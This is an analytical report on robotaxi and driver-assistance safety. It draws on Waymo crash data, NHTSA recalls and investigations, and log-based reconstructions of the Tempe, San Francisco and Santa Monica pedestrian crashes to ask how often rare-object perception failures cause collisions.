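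So far, the published results cover only human drivers, but they give reason for caution about assigning causes from reports. Kusano and colleagues compared police data on pedestrians crossing the road with video of near-crashes. Cases in which a driver stopped to let a pedestrian cross and blocked the view of the driver in the next lane made up 24 percent of the near-crashes but only about 1 percent of the police-reported crashes. The difference may be real, or police reports may often omit the stopped car. If so, reports could also omit a piece of cardboard that makes a robotaxi brake.

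### What other companies publish

Waymo is unusual in publishing enough data for outsiders to calculate its crash rates. IIHS says Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage and other companies do not, while Teoh and colleagues say the others release either no mileage or very limited figures. Their sample includes 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving the remaining companies, but these counts cannot be converted into crash rates.

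Some mileage has become public through regulators instead. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco using the miles they had reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. At the time, Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. The study counts collisions with pedestrians separately but puts those with cyclists and scooters under "Multiple Vehicle Collision", so comparing its single-vehicle crashes with those of IIHS would be misleading.

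Even without mileage, the mix of crashes is somewhat informative. None of Cruise's 41 police-reportable driverless crashes was a collision with a fixed object, though 4 were of other or unknown types. T-bone crashes were the largest group, with 12. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's car a primary or possible primary contributor in 9 of the 41, or 22 percent, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. Cruise's driverless cars mostly drove in San Francisco on streets with low speed limits, so the difference may be due as much to location as to software.

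### Who chooses the categories

One objection to these analyses is that Waymo selects the outcomes, defines the crash types and keeps the logs. Its choices affect what readers see. For example, in September 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from the results displayed on its page (Waymo, 2025, release notes). Many of those crashes caused only property damage, and collisions with objects are more likely to appear among such crashes than among those that caused injuries.

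Waymo's stated reason was that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers there look better than they are. The IIHS figures support this. In San Francisco, 53 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes involved injuries, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. San Francisco's drivers probably have more minor crashes than the police records show, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting explains part of the gap. Waymo also kept the police-reported results available for download.

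More importantly, anyone can check the count. Waymo publishes its miles by location and a list of its crashes, with the federal report number and assigned outcome groups for each. A researcher who disagrees with the groupings can look up the reports and sort them again. IIHS sorted the federal data itself and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to the 82 percent on Waymo's page for the longer period. Jang's comparison of crash mixes is consistent with these results for single-vehicle crashes.

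Insurance claims are another check, because they come from people who say a Waymo harmed them or their property. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims over about 25 million miles. The owner of a broken gate could file such a claim, so if the cars had often caused costly damage to gates and fences, some of it should have appeared in the claims. However, the published result doesn't separate damage to gates from damage to cars, and Waymo took part in the study.

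The IIHS study isn't fully independent either. It uses Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' narratives, nearly all of which contained redactions. Two of its three authors, Teoh and Kidd, had worked with Waymo employees on a checklist of good practice for such studies.

If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 percent, all of its crash rates would look about 9 percent too low, but the share of injury crashes that involved a single vehicle would still be 2 of 182. The crash narratives are a bigger weakness than the mileage, because IIHS had to rely on them to decide who mainly caused each crash.

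The agreement between Waymo and IIHS also concerns how often the cars crash, not why. Waymo says it can generally use only the categories in human crash data, although its own sensors record each crash in far more detail. This limit is sensible for comparing robotaxis with people, but counting how many of Waymo's own crashes began with an object its software missed doesn't require a human benchmark.

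Waymo has previously published more detail about individual events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in the cars and includes collisions that happened only in simulation. It describes the one case in which a Waymo would have run into a vehicle ahead. Another driver had cut in and braked immediately, apparently out of hostility. A similar description of each object collision, including what the system had detected and when, would resolve most of the cases that the crash tables leave unclear.

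## Recall filings and defect investigations: collisions with a stated cause

A recall report is often the closest the public gets to a company's own explanation of what its system got wrong. The manufacturer must describe the defect, the remedy, and the events that led to the filing. Defects in automated driving systems are usually in the software, so the description often identifies the system's mistake.

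Companies don't have to fill in the form's field for the cause. Waymo gave no cause in its filings on the towed pickup, the utility pole, the flooded road, or the chains and gates, but Zoox and Avride have filled in the field.

A recall filing that states a cause isn't always more informative than one that doesn't. Waymo's filing on the utility pole gives no cause but lists four conditions for a crash. When Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person lying beside the car, it told NHTSA the cause was that the car might not detect such a person below 0.5 meters per second, about 1 mph. This repeats the defect without explaining it. Zoox's mention of lost tracking suggests that the software dropped a person it had already detected, but a blind spot in the sensors could have the same effect.

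### A pickup, a pole and sixteen barriers

Waymo said the towed pickup was facing backwards, so the wheels that steer were at the rear. They were turned to one side, which made the pickup travel at a constant angle instead of following in the tow truck's track. The tow truck was also driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane.

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo didn't state how its software had predicted the pickup would move. The software may have expected the pickup to swing in behind the tow truck, as a trailer would, or to drive off in the direction it was pointing.

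The tow truck didn't stop after the first collision, and a second Waymo car was in a collision minutes later. Two cars are unlikely to have the same chance sensor fault so close together, so the error was probably in the software they shared. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo began updating its 444 cars nine days later. It called such encounters "exceptionally rare", but filed the recall in February 2024 after discussing the collisions with NHTSA on five dates.

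Other towed objects may have caused problems after that update. On May 13, 2024, a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree, according to a list of incidents in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). In a second letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how its system accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as objects on a trailer. A system could correctly recognize a towed tree as a tree and still misjudge it.

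The utility pole crash happened eight days after the tree incident. Low damage scores presumably keep a car from braking hard for objects like paper bags, but the score was far too low for a wooden pole. Waymo's map specifications call for a hard road edge between a pole and the drivable surface, which would have given the system a reason to stay away from the pole regardless of the score. Waymo told NHTSA that it was updating the map to meet those specifications, so the map had fallen short of them at this kind of location.

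Waymo recalled the software and map in 672 cars. Nothing in its account suggests that the pole was unusual.

The recall for chains and gates covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited 7 of them, and Waymo told the agency about the other 9. This recall covers the most collisions with objects, but Waymo told NHTSA only that the fault lay in detection or response, so it is unclear whether perception failed.

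Individual crash reports suggest that both explanations may apply. In February 2024, a Waymo in Los Angeles approached an automatic gate that had started to close, and the car's right side hit the gate at 8 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7308*, a copy of the federal crash report on a third-party website, mentions no reaction by the car. In August 2024, another Waymo was passing a closing gate in Scottsdale, Arizona. It slowed and moved left in response, but the gate hit one of its sensors, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357*. The Scottsdale car had clearly detected the gate, but it may have misjudged how far the gate would swing or started past it too late.

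Waymo had identified chains and gates as an area for improvement before NHTSA began asking about them. It released new software on November 7, 2024, and finished installing it across the fleet on December 26. The last of the 16 collisions happened between those dates, so the car involved may or may not have had the update.

These collisions continued after the update. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561* describes one in Atlanta in April 2025, in which a Waymo stopped behind a passenger car at a closed gate arm. The arm rose to let the passenger car through, and the Waymo then hit the arm at 5 mph. As in the December 2024 gate-arm collision in Los Angeles, the Waymo had waited for the arm, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the crash.

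### From 22 incidents to 367

The pole and barrier recalls both came during PE24016, an NHTSA investigation of Waymo. The agency opened it on May 13, 2024, as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes. The other 5 came from public sources and involved behavior such as driving in opposing lanes.

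Ten days later, the list had grown to 31 incidents: 20 from crash reports, the new utility pole crash, and 10 from posts and videos on sites such as Reddit and YouTube. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to each incident and to provide video of the 30 seconds before each reported crash. It also asked for this video alongside synchronized renderings of the car's planned path and how it had predicted other road users would move. If these didn't explain the car's behavior, Waymo was to add views of what the car had perceived.

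This evidence is needed to tell the five kinds of failure apart. If a chain is visible on video but absent from the car's model of the street, the system missed it. If the model includes the chain and the planned path still runs through it, the fault lies in how the system interpreted the chain or planned its response. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and its recall report on chains and gates does not break down the failures by kind.

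In a second letter on June 11, NHTSA greatly broadened the investigation. It asked for every incident from July 2021 through June 2024 in which a Waymo vehicle touched a stationary object or vehicle in a way that did or reasonably could cause damage or injury. It also asked about likely traffic violations and wrong responses to traffic control devices. That term normally covers signs, signals and road markings, but for this investigation NHTSA included gates and chains that control traffic on private property. A chain across a parking-lot entrance is therefore treated more like a traffic signal than like road debris.

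NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation after 14 months without further action (Shepardson, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, Reuters, 2025). Asianet Newsable (2025) reports a final count of 367 incidents, including 109 crashes.

| Stage of PE24016 | Incidents | Crashes | Crashes as a share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, May 13, 2024 | 22 | 17 | 77% |
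| First letter, May 23, 2024 | 31 | 21 | 68% |
| Closing, July 2025 | 367 | 109 | 30% |

The increase probably came more from the broader request than from any change in how the cars drove. Crashes became a smaller share of the incidents because Waymo had to report behavior that caused no damage and that outsiders would rarely have noticed.

The recalls explain few of the 109 crashes. The pickup, pole and barrier recalls together cover 19 collisions. Even if all 19 are among the 109, no recall report gives a cause for the other 90. Some of these may involve parked vehicles, which NHTSA had named as a concern from the beginning. Neither of the two recalls the agency cited when it closed the case was about parked vehicles.

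NHTSA first raised its complaint about "clearly visible objects" in the May 23 letter, where it also first asked about the causes, so the complaint was a reason to investigate rather than a finding.

### Recalls about ordinary traffic

Several other companies' collision recalls involve familiar road users, so Waymo's recalls alone give an incomplete picture. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Cruise said the car had detected both halves of the bus. When the rear half blocked its view of the front half, the software kept predicting the rear's motion from what it expected the front to do, and the car braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 cars.

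The bus crash, like the towed pickup case, involved two linked bodies that didn't move as the software expected. But articulated buses are common in San Francisco, and Cruise's car had recognized this one. The failure was in predicting the bus's motion, and a blocked view contributed to it.

Zoox's first recall of 2025 concerned braking. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Both riders had minor injuries (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2024). Zoox then gave the agency data on hard braking by its system. In its closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that the system had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists, motorcyclists and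 pedestrians.

One of the four collisions didn't meet the criteria for a federal crash report, so a study of those reports would have missed it. Starting from the braking data let NHTSA find crashes that the automated car contributed to without hitting anything.

In a recall of 258 vehicles, Zoox stated that its software had sometimes reacted too cautiously or "incorrectly anticipated a collision". NHTSA (2025) gives the examples of a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. The system had evidently detected both but wrongly expected to collide with them. Planning may also have contributed, because braking hard is a poor response to a motorcyclist behind the car.

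Zoox's Las Vegas recall, which covered 270 vehicles, is another clear case of misprediction. Zoox stopped operating for several days while it reviewed the crash, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Zoox's recall involving people lying beside the car is harder to classify. The defect didn't cause the e-scooter rider's collision with the stopped Zoox, but it created the risk of a second collision. Zoox told NHTSA that the system is very unlikely to lose track of a person at higher speeds, and that separate software detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The failure can reasonably be called an ordinary-object miss, although it is debatable whether these were the "normal conditions" in that definition.

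Avride's problems covered a wider range of situations. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid vehicles and objects in the road (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) reported 16 crashes of concern, one causing a minor injury. Avride's later recall report refers to 21 incidents.

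In some of the crashes, Avride cars failed to slow for stopping vehicles ahead or to yield to vehicles entering the lane. Some cars also hit stationary objects that partly blocked their path, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. Crashes happened even with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's phrase "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" describes the driving but doesn't identify which part of the system was at fault.

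When Avride recalled its software in August, it told NHTSA that the problem came from "scenario-dependent constraints" that could lead to inaccurate sideways maneuvers. This could explain the lane changes. It might also explain the collisions with objects partly in the lane, because a car has to move sideways to get around them. It less naturally explains the failure to slow behind a stopped car. Even with this stated cause, outsiders can't tell whether Avride's cars had detected the stationary objects they hit.

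### Driver assistance and stopped vehicles

Crashes involving driver-assistance systems are a useful comparison because federal agencies have studied them in more detail. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes at emergency scenes. By June 2022, the agency had identified 16 crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles.

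In most of those crashes, the car issued a forward collision warning just before impact, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. The cars therefore often detected something, but too late to avoid hitting it. NHTSA's main concern was whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 added more alerts but did not improve the system's ability to recognize fire trucks.

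The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes involving Fords with driver assistance, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In Philadelphia, the Ford hit two stationary cars, a Hyundai and a Toyota, in the left lane of Interstate 95, killing their drivers. The NTSB found that neither the driver nor the system had braked or steered just before either crash. The safety issues it identified include alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of partial automation.

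A passenger car is a familiar object, but it is unusual for one to be stopped in the left lane of an interstate. These crashes suggest that a system can respond badly to a familiar object because of where it is or how it is moving. They can't show how often a robotaxi would make the same mistake, because the systems involved rely on a human to watch the road and often use fewer sensors than a robotaxi.

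### Ten recalls by kind of failure

The next table sorts ten recalls into the five kinds of failure. Two of them, Zoox's 2026 recall for heavy smoke and Waymo's 2026 recall for flooded roads, concerned hazards rather than collisions with objects.

| Recall | Events | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | 1 | Road user mispredicted |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2024) | 2 | Rare object misjudged; also a prediction error |
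| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | 1 | Ordinary object misjudged; the map contributed |
| Waymo, chains and gates (2025) | 16 | Undecided: detection or response |
| Zoox, hard braking (2025) | 4 | Road user mispredicted; planning may have contributed |
| Zoox, Las Vegas crash (2025) | 1 | Road user mispredicted |
| Zoox, person beside the car (2025) | 1 | Ordinary object missed, in an unusual position |
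| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | 1 | Rare hazard detected but handled badly |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (2026) | 1 | Rare hazard not detected in time |
| Avride, lane changes and other crashes (2026) | 21 | None of the five: inaccurate maneuvers |

The table leaves out recalls about traffic rules and road closures, such as Waymo's for passing stopped school buses, Zoox's for crossing lane lines near intersections, and Waymo's for entering freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The table also leaves out cases that depend on a detailed reconstruction of one crash, such as Cruise's 2023 collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco and the Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica, which NHTSA (2026) is investigating.

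Two of the ten recalls, for the pickup and the smoke, describe rare-object perception failures. The chain and gate recall might also describe one. Six others concern ordinary objects or road users, and the flood recall concerns a rare hazard that the car had detected. So if each recall counts once, rare-object perception failures account for 20 to 30 percent of the recalls.

Counting events gives a much wider range. Avride's 21 incidents are best excluded because they mix lane changes with collisions involving objects of unknown types. Of the remaining 28 events, 3 (11 percent) involved a rare hazard that the system missed or misjudged. Adding all 16 collisions with chains and gates raises this to 19 (68 percent). The range is wide mostly because an "or" in one recall report makes it unclear how many of those 16 collisions should count.

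The 68 percent figure is almost certainly too high. It is correct only if every chain and gate counts as rare and every collision with one was a perception failure. Gates are common in parking lots, and the car in Scottsdale had reacted to one before the contact. Waymo could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many of the 16 collisions involved chains and how many of those chains its cars had detected.

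The lower figures also count the towed pickup as a rare-object perception failure. Classifying it as a prediction failure would leave smoke as the only clear case, which is 1 recall in 10, or 1 event in 28. But the pickup is one of the few cases in which the company itself connected the failure to an unusual configuration, so excluding it would remove some of the best evidence that rare objects matter.

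### Why the count is not a rate

These percentages describe a small set of recalls, and there is little reason to expect the same mix of causes among automated driving failures in general. A failure usually appears in a recall report only after someone has noticed it, connected it to a defect and decided that the defect warrants a filing, and each of these steps can favor some causes over others.

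PE24016 focused on single-party crashes and possible traffic violations, which made chains, gates, poles and parked cars much more likely to appear than mistakes in moving traffic. NHTSA's Zoox investigation began with crashes involving two motorcyclists and led to a recall over how the company's vehicles reacted to motorcyclists and cyclists. If the agency had followed up on different crash reports, the table would probably have different rows.

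Some failures are also easier to recognize as a pattern. Seven collisions with chains and gates look like one problem even to someone with no access to the software, who could easily treat seven wrong predictions as unrelated if they involved a bus, a cyclist, a turning van and four other situations. This could make unusual objects look more important in recalls than they are. Injuries probably have the opposite effect, since a crash that hurts a motorcyclist is more likely to get a regulator's attention than one that scratches a gate.

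The number of events behind a recall varies for reasons unrelated to how common the failure is. Waymo filed after a single collision with a pole, but its recall for chains and gates covers two years of collisions. If Waymo had filed a separate recall after each collision with a barrier, the table would have 15 more rows and rare objects would seem to be the main cause of failures.

A recall's size measures how many cars had the software rather than how often it failed, because cars that share software usually share its defects, whether a defect has caused one collision or none. Waymo's recall for the pickup covered 444 cars, its recall for chains and gates covered 1,212, and its recall for flooded roads covered 3,791, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The increase mostly reflects the growth of the fleet.

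Companies had often fixed the problem before they filed a recall. Waymo finished installing its software fix for chains and gates more than four months before its safety board decided on a recall. The company said the recall's purpose was to fulfill "relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Zoox had updated its cars to address hard braking by November 2024 and filed its recall the following March. Companies that regularly update their software presumably also correct mistakes that never lead to a recall, but there is no public list of those corrections to compare with the recalls.

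## Crash investigations that read the vehicle's logs

A crash narrative or recall report gives a company's summary of what went wrong. The car's logs record when a sensor detected an object, how the software classified it, where the software predicted it would go, and what the car planned to do. Investigators can use these logs to tell whether the system never detected a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but predicted they would stay still.

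Logs can also show that people's accounts of a crash are wrong. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and its operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found no interaction with the tablet at that time, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. After a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's press staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. An outside review that Cruise (2024) later published describes how the car then drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath it.

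To decide whether something caused a crash, investigators have to ask whether the crash would have happened without it. The logs record only what did happen, so investigators usually answer this question with a simulation or a calculation of stopping distance, which is less certain than the log itself. More than one cause can meet this test in the same crash, as with Waymo's four conditions for hitting the utility pole.

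### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its system in a modified Volvo SUV, with one operator at the wheel. At about 10 p.m., the SUV was driving itself along a street with a 45 mph limit while a woman pushed a bicycle across, away from any crosswalk. NTSB reconstructed what the system made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
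| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the SUV's path |
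| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It therefore tracked a woman walking across the road for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the SUV.

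Even if the software had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not given it "crossing the road" as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from their observed motion, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared. In such emergencies, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

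When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about a second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

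Removing only the one-second pause, the best-known detail of this crash, would probably have changed little. The system would still have calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it would have sounded the alert a second earlier, about when the operator looked up anyway.

Also removing the rule against hard braking might have made a large difference. Volvo simulated how the SUV's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have responded. The SUV missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulated braking began 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognized the emergency. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly,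 so the real result might have been worse.

Better perception and prediction would probably have prevented the crash too. Uber reran the event with software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her crossing and braked in time. Uber had changed several things by then, so the result doesn't show whether keeping her past positions would have been enough or whether the system also had to classify her correctly.

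An attentive operator could probably also have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The pedestrian's decision to cross there also passes the test, since the collision would not have happened without it.

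A researcher who had to give this crash a single label could defend any of four:

- perception, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian;
- prediction, because it expected her to stand still or follow the lane;
- planning, because it didn't brake hard once it recognized the emergency;
- supervision, because the operator was looking at her phone.

All four descriptions are accurate. California's disengagement categories required the same kind of choice, usually with much less information.

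### San Francisco, October 2023

The engineering firm Exponent analyzed this crash for Cruise, using Cruise's data and event-replay software. Its report is detailed, but the public version has many redactions, and Exponent states that it can't guarantee the accuracy of the data it received. Koopman (2024) is an independent academic analysis, but it relies on the same material rather than a separate reading of the logs.

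The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 38.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her | The robotaxi detects the pedestrian and classifies her correctly |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| 1.17 seconds before | She separates from the Nissan |
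| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.3 seconds before | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 seconds before | It starts to brake and steer |
| Impact | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | It comes to a brief stop |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
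| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest |

The impact and the dragging had different causes, so they need separate tests.

The robotaxi would not have hit her if the Nissan hadn't thrown her into its path. The robotaxi's trouble tracking her after that probably mattered less. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid her completely, and that was when she landed in its lane. Even with perfect tracking from then on, it would have had no time to react, although earlier braking could have reduced the impact speed.

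The robotaxi had an earlier chance to react when the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it planned its own route without accounting for what such a collision might do. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor, but also concludes that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion seems too generous, since by Exponent's own figures the robotaxi had about 2.1 seconds after that collision to start braking.

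A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimates that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from the robotaxi's speed, or at least 3.1 seconds in total. A driver who started reacting when the Nissan hit her would have had 2.9 seconds.

The robotaxi compares much less favorably with an alert driver after the impact. Exponent judged that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. The robotaxi also detected a collision, but it got the location wrong. Just before contact, the lidar sensors used by the collision software could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and treated the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making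 an emergency stop.

Without that error, the car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the updated software in its recall of 950 vehicles would also have kept the car in place. The dragging also required a second error, in the car's map. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car would presumably have had no reason to move.

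Correctly classifying the woman as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging, because Cruise's software responded the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle. The car would have stayed still if the software had located her accurately. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs under the car but did not track them.

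### Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old on a street beside an elementary school during morning drop-off. She fell, then walked to the curb and reported minor injuries.

Accounts of the scene differ. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car, describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and a girl who got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV ahead. The difference matters because a careful driver has more reason to expect children to emerge from a line of cars outside a school than from behind a single parked SUV.

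Police said the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). If she had used the crosswalk, or if the queue hadn't hidden her, the crash probably wouldn't have happened.

No public evidence points to a perception failure. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NTSB's preliminary findings, released in March, confirm the initial speed and the braking but don't give the time of detection, the speed at impact, or a probable cause. Neither NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published final findings since.

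Waymo also cites a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, so the benefit would be substantial. Waymo's post doesn't name the model or give its inputs. The result is still plausible, because a human who braked as hard as the Waymo would have hit her at that speed after starting to brake only about a quarter to half a second later.

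However, the comparison puts the human driver in the "same situation", which presumably includes driving at 17 mph, so it can't show whether the car should have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining that question as part of its investigation into whether the Waymo was cautious enough around a school at drop-off time and obeyed the posted limits.

The speed limit where the Waymo hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Under constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car can stop from just under 16 mph in the distance it needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had started braking at the same point, it might have stopped just short of the girl. This rough calculation uses rounded speeds and doesn't establish that 17 mph was unreasonable, but it suggests that the choice of speed, which is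 part of planning, could pass the test even if perception worked perfectly.

### Whether these pedestrians were rare objects

Pedestrians outside crosswalks are not rare in cities. In Tempe, a one-day count recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the stretch of road where the crash happened, though a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Its test fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times.

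Uber had chosen to discard past positions and to leave midblock crossing out of the list of pedestrian goals. These choices would have made it harder to predict the path of anyone who crossed there and whose classification kept changing. The software may also have had trouble classifying a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, which is arguably rarer than a person on foot. Its repeated switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" gives this explanation some support.

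The Santa Monica case is clearer, since children near a school in the morning are an ordinary hazard.

The San Francisco crash is the best candidate for a rare-object perception failure. Cars seldom encounter a person lying face down in the lane, and even less often one who is partly underneath them. The system misjudged the woman's position, which perception has to estimate, but it had classified her correctly for most of the previous 38 seconds. Her position on the ground and the way she got there were rare. By the standard applied to the person lying beside the Zoox, the system missed an ordinary object in an unusual position. The count of rare-object failures is therefore one out of three cases if unusual positions qualify, and zero if they don't.

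### Why three crashes can't give a rate

Even if these three crashes were a random sample, finding no rare objects among them would reveal little about how often rare objects cause crashes. If rare objects caused 63 percent of all crashes, a random sample of three would still include no such crashes about one time in twenty.

The sample is also far from random. Investigators studied these crashes closely because a car had hit a person. The NTSB doesn't investigate when a robotaxi touches a chain at 5 mph, so detailed investigations tend to involve pedestrians and other people whom a car can seriously hurt. These crashes also involved three companies' systems at different stages of development, and one system relied on a human operator to handle emergencies.

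Besides the fatal crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, unlike in the fatal crash, another vehicle hit the Uber. In two, a passing pedestrian vandalized it. The Uber was the striking vehicle in the other two. In one, it hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and in the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The bollard is plausibly a rare object, which would mean that rare objects were involved in 1 of the 37 incidents, or 1 of the 2 in which the Uber was the striking vehicle.

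The cases also come from different amounts of driving. According to Cruise, the San Francisco crash was the first time in more than five million miles that one of its cars injured a pedestrian. Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Even if we know how one crash in that many miles happened, we can't tell how often the software makes similar mistakes.

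To estimate a rate, investigators would need to do the same kind of log analysis on a random sample of crashes, including minor ones. If they examined 100 crashes and found that errors in perceiving rare objects contributed to 10, the true share would probably be between 5 and 18 percent.

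## Robotaxis at emergency scenes and in unusual road situations

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station's doors can delay a fire engine without hitting anything, so the company has no crash to report. Most of the evidence about such failures comes from recall filings and from people who had to deal with the cars, such as firefighters, police officers and school bus drivers.

Different errors can look the same to an observer. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a freeway lane closed by a row of cones. The system may not have detected the cones, or it may have detected them without inferring that the lane was closed. It may also have recognized the closure but entered anyway because it gave more weight to keeping away from a truck. Training on more pictures of cones would help only with the first error.

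### What San Francisco's firefighters recorded

The San Francisco Fire Department logged its encounters with robotaxis while Cruise and Waymo were expanding in the city. In August 2023, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told California regulators that the department had recorded 55 incidents so far that year. Robotaxis had blocked fire engines, driven up to hoses in use and entered streets that crews had closed.

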